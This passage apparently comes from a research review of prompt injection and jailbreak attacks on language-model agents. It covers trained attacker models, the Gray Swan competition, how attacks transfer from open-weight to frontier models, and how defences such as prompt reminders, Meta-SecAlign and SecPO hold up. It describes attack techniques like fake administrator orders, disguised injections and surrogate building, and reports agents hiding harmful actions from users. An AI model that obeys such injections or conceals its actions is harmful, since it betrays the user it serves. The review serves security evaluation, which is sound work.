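The clearest evidence comes from prompt injection. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, to write injections against two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Luna and the more robust Terra. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 agent tasks and 560 injection cases in shopping, software development and daily life. They trained the attacker only on the software development cases and could see only the targets' outputs.

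Training directly on either target failed completely. The training method has the attacker write a group of K injections for each case and compares those that succeed with those that fail. If all of them fail, there is nothing to compare and the attacker learns nothing. When each injection succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

P(useful group) = 1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

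With groups of ten, for example, about 40% of the groups are useful at a success rate of 5%, but only 1% are useful at a rate of 0.1%. The untrained attacker's success rate against Luna and Terra was practically zero.

Yin and colleagues therefore trained the same attacker on a series of increasingly robust targets. Before each stage, they checked that the attacker already succeeded at least occasionally against the next target. The figures below are Success@10.

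| Targets used in training, in order | Success@10 on Luna | Success@10 on Terra |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then the tested model | 87.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

If the median fit for jailbreaks applied here, a 45% success rate would require an attacker somewhat more capable than Terra. The attacker was a four-billion-parameter model, which is far less capable than Terra, and it had ten tries instead of 25. The formula evidently cannot predict how often a trained attacker will succeed.

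These results also show that an evaluator's conclusion can depend heavily on the attacker's first training target. Luna seemed almost immune to injections when the attacker trained first against GPT-4o-mini, but the same small model broke Luna in most cases when it trained first against GPT-5-nano. An evaluator who had tried only the first approach would have wrongly concluded that Luna was almost immune, despite using a trained, adaptive attacker.

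The attacker trained against Terra also worked on other models. Without further training, it reached a Success@10 of 47.3% against GPT-6 Luna and 21.8% against Gemini 3.6 Flash. The untrained attacker, the original Qwen model, had never succeeded against either. The trained attacker also succeeded in 87.1% of cases against a Qwen model with SecOPD, a form of extra training meant to resist adaptive injections. Against that model, the untrained attacker scored 0% and a fixed injection 3.6%, so a test with either would have made the defence look excellent.

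Yin and colleagues also trained the attacker further on a new target, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which raised its Success@10 against that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. The upgraded attacker then reached 73.9% against the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injections. Without the extra training, the attacker reached 22.0% against Muse Spark 1.3. Part of the newer version's apparent safety came from testing it with an older attacker.

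An attacker needs continued training if the target's developer uses the attacker's attacks to train the target. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-Red together with the models it attacked, so that both improved. In separate controlled experiments with the same method, they trained a different attacker model against a smaller GPT-5 model. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defending model learned to stop its current strategy, and rose again when the attacker found a new one. These drops did not mean that the attacker had become worse, because its later versions were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defending model.

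OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's average success rate against the finished model was below 4% in one set of injection tests. Yin and colleagues' much smaller attacker succeeded in 18.3% of its single attempts against Terra and 69.6% against Luna. The two tests used different tasks and set the target to different levels of reasoning effort, so the rates do not show that the smaller attacker is better. But GPT-Red's low rate is weaker evidence of safety than a low rate from an attacker that was not used in training would be.

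### The forecast for human red-teamers

Panfilov and colleagues also conclude that human attackers will eventually become ineffective against new models, because models become much more capable from one year to the next and people do not. This assumes that the capability gap affects human attackers in the same way as it affects attacker models.

If a skilled person is equivalent to an attacker model with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.90, the median fit predicts a success rate of 50% against a target scoring 0.85, 31% against one scoring 0.90 and 11% against one scoring 0.95. Small errors in the score have large effects in the range of the last two targets, so the decline could come considerably earlier or later.

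An exam score probably doesn't place a person correctly on the curve either. An experienced attacker may know little chemistry or law but have years of practice getting models to misbehave. People also work in groups and share what they find. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, the participants as a group did better than the automated search.

Wallace and colleagues compared human attackers with models on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. They replaced the participants' injections with ones written by models and used GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the participants when it wrote a single injection without being able to test it. It did better when it could first try its injections on the target, and GPT-Red did best, well ahead of the participants.

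One would expect this if attacker models improve while people stay the same. However, the comparison involves only one target, so it does not show that human success falls as targets become more capable. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, so its lead over GPT-5.5 came from training in attacks, not from a more capable starting model. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of situations or kinds of attack that it would not generate.

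The forecast also assumes that people attack without help from a model. GPT-Red responds well to examples and general strategic advice, so a person can choose the approach and leave the wording and the hundreds of trials to the model. A person and model working together this way get stronger whenever the model does. If evaluators test a new system only with people who write attacks by hand, a falling success rate may reflect the limits of that method, even while attackers who use models succeed as often as before.

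## Whether successful attacks on open-weight models also work on frontier models

A transfer attack is a text developed on one model, the source, and tried unchanged on another, the target. Transfer is upward if the target is more robust than the source, meaning that attacks succeed against it less often, and downward if the target is less robust. This differs from using an attacker model on a new target, as Yin and colleagues did with the one they trained, because the attacker model writes fresh text for that target.

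If attacks on open-weight models often worked on frontier models, anyone could develop one on a downloaded model and use it on a frontier model at the first attempt, without first sending queries that might reveal the attack. Evaluators could also test frontier models with less effort by reusing attacks developed on open-weight models.

### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with several model developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by planting injections in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as an email account in 18 scenarios, worked on software in 15, and operated a computer from screenshots in 8. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant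 to look for urgent emails, and an injection in a marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user. In most scenarios a program checked the action and a language model judged the agent's final reply. Participants could see the whole conversation leading up to the injection and knew which action the agent had to take, so they had more information than most real attackers. They could try an injection, read the response and revise the text before submitting it. Gray Swan hid the models' names and asked developers to switch off any separate filters.

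The participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8% for Kimi K2, an open-weight model. Frontier models therefore had both the lowest and the highest rates, and an attack transferred from Kimi K2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro goes to a model that was easier to attack.

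These rates are per attempt. In the main rounds, at least one attack succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. Successes accumulated at a steady pace on every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

The concealment rule lowers the ASR, because an agent that obeys an injection and then mentions it to the user counts as a failed attack. Roughly,

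P(success) = P(harmful action) × P(concealed, given harmful action).

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, these two factors were about 16% and 53%. For Opus they were about 2% and 24%, so the rate at which Opus took the harmful action was about four times its ASR.

Capability was a poor predictor of robustness. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's ASR with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31 (p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so greater capability could be strongly protective or mildly harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the test, yet Gemini's ASR was nearly twice Kimi's. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust, with ASRs of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's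 family and training matter more than its capability.

### Rerunning the successful attacks

To measure transfer, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran every attack once on each of the 13 models and on two others.

| Source of the attacks | Number of attacks | ASR on Claude Opus 4.5 | ASR on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
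| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun on the source) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open-weight) | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

An attack that has worked once does not work every time, even on the same model. When the researchers reran attacks on their own sources, those from Claude and GPT models succeeded at least 50% of the time, and Dziemian and colleagues report comparable rates for less robust models such as Qwen3 VL. Transfer should therefore be compared with the rerun rate instead of with 100%:

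retention = ASR on the new target / ASR when rerun on the source.

If Opus's attacks worked 55% of the time on Opus, for instance, an attack success rate (ASR) of 44% on another model would mean a retention of 80%. An ASR of 81% would mean that they worked better on that model than on Opus. The Qwen attacks had almost no retention on Opus, although many of them worked again on Qwen.

Over all 2,679 attacks, the ASR was 53% for Qwen3 VL, 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% for Opus. These averages depend on the mixture of attacks, most of which came from the more vulnerable models, and they include each competing model's own attacks. Opus's 2.5% is about 67 successes, at least 22 of which were reruns of attacks that had already succeeded against it. Its ASR on attacks from other models was at most about 1.7%.

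Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome thorough safety training exploits a weakness that most models share, while attacks on vulnerable models rely on simpler tricks. But the design of the competition could produce some of the same pattern. The 44 attacks on Opus come only from scenarios in which someone broke it, and these were probably the easiest scenarios on every model. Participants could also reuse a promising text across models, so an attack that broke Opus may work on a weaker model because it was first developed there. The sample is also small enough that an ASR of 44% across 44 attacks has a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 59%.

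Gray Swan has published 95 of the Qwen attacks. Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that they were safe to release because none had worked on any closed model. Gray Swan chose them for that reason, so they cannot be used to estimate how often attacks on Qwen transfer. Hofer and colleagues still cite them to support their finding that attacks on small open-weight models rarely work on frontier models. The full set of 276 Qwen attacks is better evidence, and its transfer rates range from 0% to 64% depending on the target.

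A few attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that presented the injection as the controls of a simulated world. Together, these texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### Strings from a small open-weight model

Hofer and colleagues tested upward transfer more directly. They used GCG to optimise injections on the small model Qwen3-4B, then tried the finished injections on seven other models. Some injections were for a single task that the attacker knew in advance. Others were universal, meaning that GCG optimised one set of tokens to work across 18 combinations of user task and attacker's goal.

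The researchers transferred only injections that had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B, from 20 AgentDojo cases. This selection explains the high ASR on Qwen3-4B in the table below. Across all 80 cases, the ASR there was 23.0% for single-task injections and 24.1% for universal ones.

| Target | Single-task GCG | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
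| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the injections retained between 35% and 76% of their success rate. Model size made little difference. The injections still worked more than a fifth of the time on the 235-billion-parameter models, which are nearly sixty times as large as the source model. Outside the family, they retained at most 16% of their success rate, for universal injections on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

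All of these injections came from one source model and one method. Hofer and colleagues point out that optimising a string on several source models at once might help it transfer. They did not try transferring the readable injections that TAP found on Qwen3-4B. These might also have transferred better than GCG's strings.

### Attacking GPT-5 directly

An evaluator who relied on the transferred strings would have reported an ASR below 2% for GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues also ran TAP directly on GPT-5, over all 80 cases, with another copy of GPT-5 as the attacker model. The ASR was 4.5% for single-task injections and 4.7% for universal ones. But Success@4, the share of cases broken at least once, was about 14% for single-task injections and 30% for universal ones.

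The 30% figure must be based on more than four of the 24 tries per case, because four tries with an average success rate of 4.7% can break at most 18.8% of the cases (4 × 4.7%). The universal injections did better than the single-task ones because their successes were spread over more cases. However, they never worked in the travel setting, which the researchers had left out of the optimisation.

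A better search might have found successful attacks in more cases. TAP's evaluator model, here GPT-5-mini, predicted whether each attack would work, but only 29.4% of the attacks it predicted would work on GPT-5 did. Some searches may therefore have stopped early with an injection that didn't work.

The choice of attacker model mattered too. Hofer and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini as the attacker and kept everything else the same.

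| Target | Type of injection | ASR, GPT-5-mini as attacker | ASR, GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | single-task | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | universal | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | single-task | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | universal | 0.4% | 4.7% |

GPT-5 would have seemed almost immune to universal injections if it had been tested only with the weaker attacker. A universal injection has to work in many situations, and writing one apparently takes much more skill than writing an injection for a known task.

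Part of the difference comes from refusals rather than skill. GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write an injection, and sometimes wrote one that warned the target not to trust it. Describing the work to GPT-5-mini as a defensive security test cut the share of failed searches that ended in a refusal or an empty injection from about 47% to 23%. GPT-5 refused even less often.

The test also favours cautious targets. GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking the user for more details, and AgentDojo has no user who can answer, so the attack failed. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) reports the same behaviour in Claude Haiku 4.5. A real user might notice the attack when asked, or might approve the action.

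### Why transfer looks one-sided

In the competition, participants wrote different attacks for different models. TRAP, the web-agent benchmark by Korgul and colleagues, used the same 630 injections on all six models, which makes it easier to see how the models' weaknesses overlap. Nobody developed these injections on a particular model, so the "source" here is just any model on which an injection worked.

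Of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5, 71 (88.8%) also worked on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. In the opposite direction, transfer was only 26.0%. Both percentages describe the same 71 injections. The transfer rate from model A to model B is

(number that work on both) / (number that work on A),

and DeepSeek-R1 fell for 273 injections. Even if all 80 of GPT-5's had been among them, the rate from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 could not have exceeded 80/273, or 29.3%. Whenever one model falls for far more injections than another, transfer will look much better downward than upward.

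It is more informative to compare transfer with chance. Across the whole benchmark, 12.7% of the injections worked on GPT-5. If the weaknesses of the two models were unrelated, about 12.7% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 would also work on GPT-5. The actual figure of 26.0% is about twice that. In the other direction, 88.8% is also about twice DeepSeek-R1's overall ASR of 43.3%. The ratio is always the same both ways, because it equals

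630 × (number that work on both) / (number that work on A × number that work on B).

| Open-weight model | Injections that worked on it | Share that also worked on GPT-5 | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 26.0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 38.0% | 3.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 56.7% | 4.5 |

Korgul and colleagues conclude that injections transfer better when they come from a more robust model. Maverick complicates this conclusion because more than half of the injections that worked on it also worked on GPT-5, but its low attack success rate may reflect a lack of ability rather than robustness. A simpler explanation is that when few injections work on a model, for whatever reason, those few tend to be the ones that work on most models.

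An injection may transfer because it is attached to a prominent button on a page the agent has to read, rather than because of its wording. Of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5, 77 used a button instead of a link, and buttons also accounted for most of the successes on the other five models.

In TRAP, 26% to 57% of successful attacks on open-weight models also worked on frontier models, but in the competition, 0% of those on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The targets and tasks were different, and TRAP attacks needed only one click to succeed. How the attacks were developed probably matters too. A competitor attacking Qwen revises a text until it works on Qwen and then stops, so the text may be no stronger than necessary to work on that model. TRAP used a fixed set of injections, some of which happened to be strong enough to work on GPT-5.

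### Why some attacks transfer and others do not

GCG selects each token for its effect on the source model's probabilities. The resulting string may depend on features of that model's vocabulary and training that models in the same family partly share and other companies' models do not. This would explain why Hofer's strings kept working within the Qwen family and mostly failed outside it. Readable attacks can also depend on a model's format. In the competition, injections that imitated the agent's own reasoning had the highest ASR of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, but they transferred slightly less well than several others. The researchers think this may be because reasoning formats differ between models.

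Another explanation is that frontier models have learned to ignore simple tricks that still work on small models. Many of TAP's successful injections on Qwen3-4B were fake urgent orders from an administrator or false statements that the earlier conversation had ended. A generic order of this type often worked on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and continued with the user's task. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary content, such as payment details in a bill, or made the attacker's action seem like a required step in the user's task.

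TAP stops once it finds a successful injection, so on Qwen3-4B it often stops at a crude order before trying a disguised one. The search would have to continue after its first success, or run on a harder target, to produce the sort of injection that works on GPT-5.

The third explanation concerns how models represent text internally. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They took 10,000 ordinary prompts and recorded, for each prompt, which 100 others a model represents most similarly. This gives a network of links G between prompts for each model. The similarity of models A and B is the number of links they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two networks:

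similarity = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|.

The researchers then sent each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts to every model ten times. For all 380 ordered pairs of source and target models, they measured how well a prompt's average score on the source predicted whether it would work at least once on the target. The prediction was never poor when the two models represented text in very similar ways, but it was only sometimes good for dissimilar models. A jailbreak is therefore more likely to transfer if it works strongly on the source and the two models are similar in this way.

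Angell and colleagues also made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. In one pair, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. An attacker could therefore, in principle, build a surrogate for a frontier model from harmless conversations alone. However, Angell and colleagues tested only open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and imitation may change more than the imitator's representations.

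*Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement* (2026) gives a more specific version of this explanation. Earlier research had found that refusal in several open-weight models depends largely on a single direction in their internal states, a pattern of activity that is strong when the model is about to refuse. The paper's method writes jailbreaks that weaken this pattern. Used unchanged on GPT-4o, a closed model, these jailbreaks worked 35.5% of the time on average, compared with 29.3% for GCG strings from the same open-weight models. GPT-4o is an old target, and a jailbreak only has to produce text, so these rates don't contradict the failure of Hofer's GCG injections on GPT-5.

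### The dispute over universal strings

The idea that attacks transfer widely goes back to the 2023 paper in which Zou and colleagues introduced GCG. They reported that strings optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight models, could also jailbreak GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this might be why the strings worked so well on OpenAI's models. The imitation experiments by Angell and colleagues make that explanation more plausible.

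In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested adversarial strings on 13 open-weight models and found that the strings transferred poorly and inconsistently. To avoid counting requests a model would have answered anyway, they subtracted its attack success rate (ASR) without the string from its ASR with it. Strings from Vicuna and Guanaco worked on some models whose only training in refusal was to copy example answers. The average gain was close to zero on all six models with preference training, which teaches a model to favour better replies over worse ones.

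Strings that Meade and colleagues optimised on these six models did not transfer reliably either, even from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat to the 13-billion-parameter version. The failure between those two versions is weak evidence about transfer, though, because even strings that GCG optimised directly on the larger version raised its ASR by only 4.0 percentage points on average.

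The two papers' results are compatible. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with its original settings, they got similar results for Vicuna, Guanaco and another lightly trained model, but no transfer to Llama 2. They attribute the papers' different findings to having tested a wider range of models. The 2023 results are for the best of three strings, whereas Meade and colleagues report the average. The 2023 experiment also used a crude text-matching test to judge success. Meade and colleagues ran the strings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 too, but drew few conclusions, since OpenAI might have added filters or trained its models against these strings after 2023.

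### Tests on later models

Developers have since replaced most of the frontier models tested in these experiments. Several papers from the autumn of 2026 include transfer tests on newer models, and their results vary as widely as the earlier ones.

*Heads of Security* (October 2026) trained attacker models against the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, had each write one injection for each of 100 goals, and tested the injections unchanged on other models. The injections from one attacker, trained against a version of GPT-OSS-20B with extra protection from prompt injection, had an ASR of 91% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a closed model, and 75% on the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Results on other targets varied greatly. More reasoning reduced the ASR on some targets but raised it on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The paper warns that a low ASR in this test does not show robustness, because the injections were not adapted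 to the new targets. High ASRs can be interpreted with less caution, although Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is an easy target that also had a high ASR in *INFUSE*.

*SEAL* (2026) studies tool poisoning, in which the attacker plants instructions through a tool that the agent uses. Attacks that exploit the structure of the text were optimised on small Qwen and Llama models and remained effective on the more capable GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Attacks that exploit the way a model reacts to contradictory information transferred less well. Attacks made on Qwen also worked better on Llama models than attacks made on Llama worked on Qwen models. *SEAL* suggests that a more restrictive source model produces more general attacks, but the Llama models were easier to attack in the first place, which would cause some of this difference even if the attacks were equally general.

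*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-14B as the source model for its jailbreaks. The attacks transferred least to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and better to Google's Gemini models, though not as well as to some others. Hofer and colleagues found the same order with injections. The developer of the target may therefore matter more than whether its weights are open, which would also fit the competition's finding that robustness depends on a model's family and training.

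Whether an attack appears to transfer can depend as much on the test set-up as on the target model. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr optimised injections on GPT-5-nano, a small closed model, and tried them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack success rate was 1.7% with one fixed attacker's goal and 16 banking tasks, but 55.8% with eight combinations of task and goal from all four AgentDojo settings. An evaluator who ran only the banking test would have concluded that these attacks do not transfer to Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the eight combinations, the same attack succeeded only 10.0% of the time on GPT-5-nano, so it worked far better on the new target than on the source. However, eight combinations is a small sample, and a single recurring pattern of odd tokens was unusually effective against Gemini.

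Gray Swan plans to repeat its competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models. Rerunning attacks from the best open-weight models each time would show whether the gap between Qwen3 VL and Opus persists as these models improve. If developers also train them harder against injections, participants will need subtler attacks to break them, and those attacks may be more likely to work on frontier models too.

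## Whether a conclusion about a defence holds when the model changes

The text of an attack, the method that found it, and the conclusion about a defence may each carry over from an open-weight model to a frontier model. Attack texts often fail to transfer. A method can still work when its old texts fail, because it can find new ones for the new model. Bayoumi and colleagues' ten-try attack broke the same layered defence on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Yet only 7% of the prompts that had beaten the defended Qwen worked when the researchers replayed them once on Llama with the same defence. The conclusion that the defence could be broken held for both models, but the attack succeeded nearly four times as often on Qwen.

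### Methods built on small models

*Claudini* (2026) tested whether an attack algorithm developed on small models works on a larger, defended one. AI agents such as Claude Code received the code and results of 33 published GCG-type attacks. An agent wrote a new variant, ran it on a fixed computing budget, read the result and tried again. In the main run, the agent developed its variants on three models of about seven billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. The artificial task was to find 15 tokens that make the model output ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning that a search could exploit, so only a better algorithm lowers the loss.

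The researchers then ran the new algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, where the injection had to make the model print one fixed word instead of answering the user. The best new algorithm succeeded on all 50 test instructions. For a fair comparison, they had also used a tuning program to adjust the settings of 25 older methods, with 100 trials for each, and the best of these reached 82%. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, the best new algorithm reached 92%. Attacks on the larger model were given ten times as much compute, but each step used roughly nine times as much, so the number of steps was similar and the model's size gave it no visible protection.

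The attack on Meta-SecAlign reused only the algorithm and optimised new tokens on that model, so it was a direct attack. It needed the model's gradients, so an outsider can't run it on a closed frontier model, though the model's developer can. The attack also only had to make the model print one word, which is much easier than making it complete an agent task.

Black-box methods can run on any target. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, rebuilt the search attack that Nasr and colleagues had used in 2025 and ran it on the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B, where it succeeded in 81.3% of 80 AgentDojo cases. But such a search needs an attacker model that will help write attacks. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused, while models from the Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek families still helped. If the best attacker model available is much less capable than the target,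 the same method produces a weaker attack.

### Two inferences and their premises

Suppose a defence fails on an open-weight model. To conclude that it will also fail on a frontier model, one has to assume that

- the attacker can run the same method on the frontier model;
- the frontier model adds no resistance of its own;
- the defence does not work better on the frontier model.

Now suppose the defence holds on the open-weight model. To conclude that it will hold on the frontier model, one has to assume that

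- the attack was strong enough to expose a weak defence;
- the open-weight model could have carried out the attacker's task;
- the defence works the same way in both models.

The assumption about added resistance is the easiest to check, by running the same attacks on several undefended models. Luo and Han (2026) did this with 19 jailbreaks and six models in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded at least once. SeqBreak and Flip disguise the request, DevMode asks the model to play a persona, and Adaptive is an attack developed on a surrogate. The number of tries per request varied by attack, from 5 to 80, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

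| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqBreak | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 60% |
| Flip | 98% | 58% | 81% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| TAP | 75% | 34% | 33% | 78% | 36% | 17% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 9% | 44% |
| DevMode | 99% | 9% | 59% | 64% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted Flip completely, although Flip worked on most requests to every other model. A defence that did nothing against Flip on Vicuna would therefore look perfect on Claude. But the newer models are not more resistant to every attack, since Adaptive succeeded far more often on Claude than on GPT-4o or Llama 2. DevMode succeeded less often on GPT-4o and Claude than the bare request, which worked 7% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude with the same number of tries. Luo and Han think safety training against well-known personas explains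 DevMode's poor results.

A frontier model often adds resistance of its own, and how much depends on the attack. A defence that fails on an open-weight model does not make a model safe by itself. But a frontier model with the same defence may still be hard to attack, for reasons unrelated to the defence.

Defences are also harder to test on frontier models because those models already resist attacks. Luo and Han left out the most capable closed models partly because the attacks scored near zero against them in pilot runs, so the defences had almost nothing to block.

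### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction in the prompt protects a model only if the model follows it while reading the attacker's text, so its strength depends as much on the model as on the wording. The safety reminder that Bayoumi and colleagues tested prevented 66% of the successful ten-try attacks on Llama-3.1-8B but only 19% of those on Qwen2.5-7B. It also raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 8.0% to 22.8%, but Qwen's only from 9.6% to 10.8%. Apparently Llama followed the reminder and Qwen mostly did not, though the two models are about the same size.

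Nguyen and colleagues compared prompt defences on five models, using tasks on which undefended agents were especially vulnerable. One defence put the user's request in brackets, told the agent to follow nothing else, and repeated this after every tool output. It lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 58.2% to 14.3%. The effect on ordinary work varied far more. Task completion under attack rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 for Gemma-3-12B. (For some models, the defended and undefended runs covered slightly different tasks, so these differences are approximate.)

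Another of their defences had the agent's own model rewrite each tool output as neutral information. It reduced the average attack success rate by 16.3 points but slightly increased it for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. Because the agent's model does the rewriting, the defence itself changes when the model changes. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also reports that the benefit of a defensive system prompt varies considerably with a model's size and architecture.

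These figures come from fixed injections, so even the 14.3% is no evidence that the instruction would hold against an adaptive attack on the same five models or on a stronger one. Such defences fail more often under longer attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested an agent that was protected by repeating its instructions after the untrusted text. The agent leaked secrets in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and in 3.8% over 277 rounds.

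A defence's failure on an open-weight model is more informative, but it can still mislead about how much the defence would help another model. Spotlighting barely affected the success of Nasr and colleagues' search attack on Llama-3.3 70B, but clearly lowered it on GPT-5 Mini. Training a model to rank its developer's instructions above text in files could explain the difference, because the model would then act on a warning that another model treats as ordinary text. The weaker conclusion that instructions alone offer no guarantee did hold across models. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses* repeated its attack on three model families, and all three leaked every secret they held, although some took longer to do so.

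### Extra training

A developer can copy a prompt from one model to another, but has to repeat extra training on each new model, which produces a new defence from the same recipe. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) applied one recipe to three open-weight models. The table gives the ASR against fixed injections before and after training, on AgentDojo and on AlpacaFarm, where the model only has to write text.

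| Model | Baseline utility on AgentDojo | AgentDojo ASR | AlpacaFarm ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% | 3.4% → 0.7% | 100% → 1.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56.7% | 4.9% → 1.2% | 87.0% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% | 26.7% → 2.2% | 100% → 0% |

On AgentDojo, the untrained Qwen3-4B already looked fairly secure, and training improved it by 2.7 points. But the same untrained model obeyed every injection on AlpacaFarm, so its low attack success rate on AgentDojo probably reflects how little it could do as an agent. Its AgentDojo results are therefore very weak evidence about the training, though the AlpacaFarm results show that the training works against fixed injections on all three models.

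The recipe seems to protect larger models more against fixed injections, since Nguyen and colleagues found a larger relative drop in ASR for the bigger of their two Llama models. It fails against the search attack on both families that researchers have tried, so the result on Llama carried over to Qwen. The search attack had an ASR of 96% against Llama with the recipe in the 2025 tests. On Qwen3.6-27B, Chen and colleagues found that the training cut the success rate of a fixed injection from 26.9% to 2.2%, but the search's only from 81.3% to 78.8%.

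Chen and colleagues then changed the recipe in two ways. The first change concerns the loss. Meta-SecAlign trains on pairs of replies to a text that contains an injection. The secure reply answers the user and the insecure one obeys the injection. Call log P(secure reply) − log P(insecure reply) a model's preference. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [preference of trained model − preference of reference model]),

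where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and β is a scaling factor, here 0.1. In Meta-SecAlign, the reference is the original undefended model reading the same injected text. Suppose its preference is −50, so it would much rather obey the injection. A trained model that is merely indifferent, with a preference of 0, then has a loss of only 0.007, and training hardly pushes it any further. SecPO shows the reference model the text with the injection removed. If its preference is now +50, the indifferent model has a loss of 5.0, and training continues until it clearly prefers the secure reply.

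The other change was to train on stronger injections. While Llama-3.1-8B was in training, an attacker model made up to 240 attempts per example to find an injection that worked on the current version. The researchers then trained Qwen3.6-27B on these saved injections, without searching for new ones. The injections helped protect Qwen even though they were written against a smaller model from a different family.

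The search attack now succeeded in 7 of the 80 AgentDojo cases, or 8.8% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 17%), compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign's recipe on the same model. In separate text-only tests, the researchers measured the effect of each change in turn.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign's recipe | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Stronger injections, old loss | 29.2% | 60.9% |
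| Stronger injections, new loss | 12.3% | 13.3% |

The full recipe worked about equally well on both models, but the stronger injections alone helped Llama much more than Qwen. One reason may be that Llama trained on injections aimed at its own current weaknesses, while Qwen trained on injections that had been aimed at another model. Someone who tested only the stronger injections, and only on Llama, would have overestimated how much they help Qwen.

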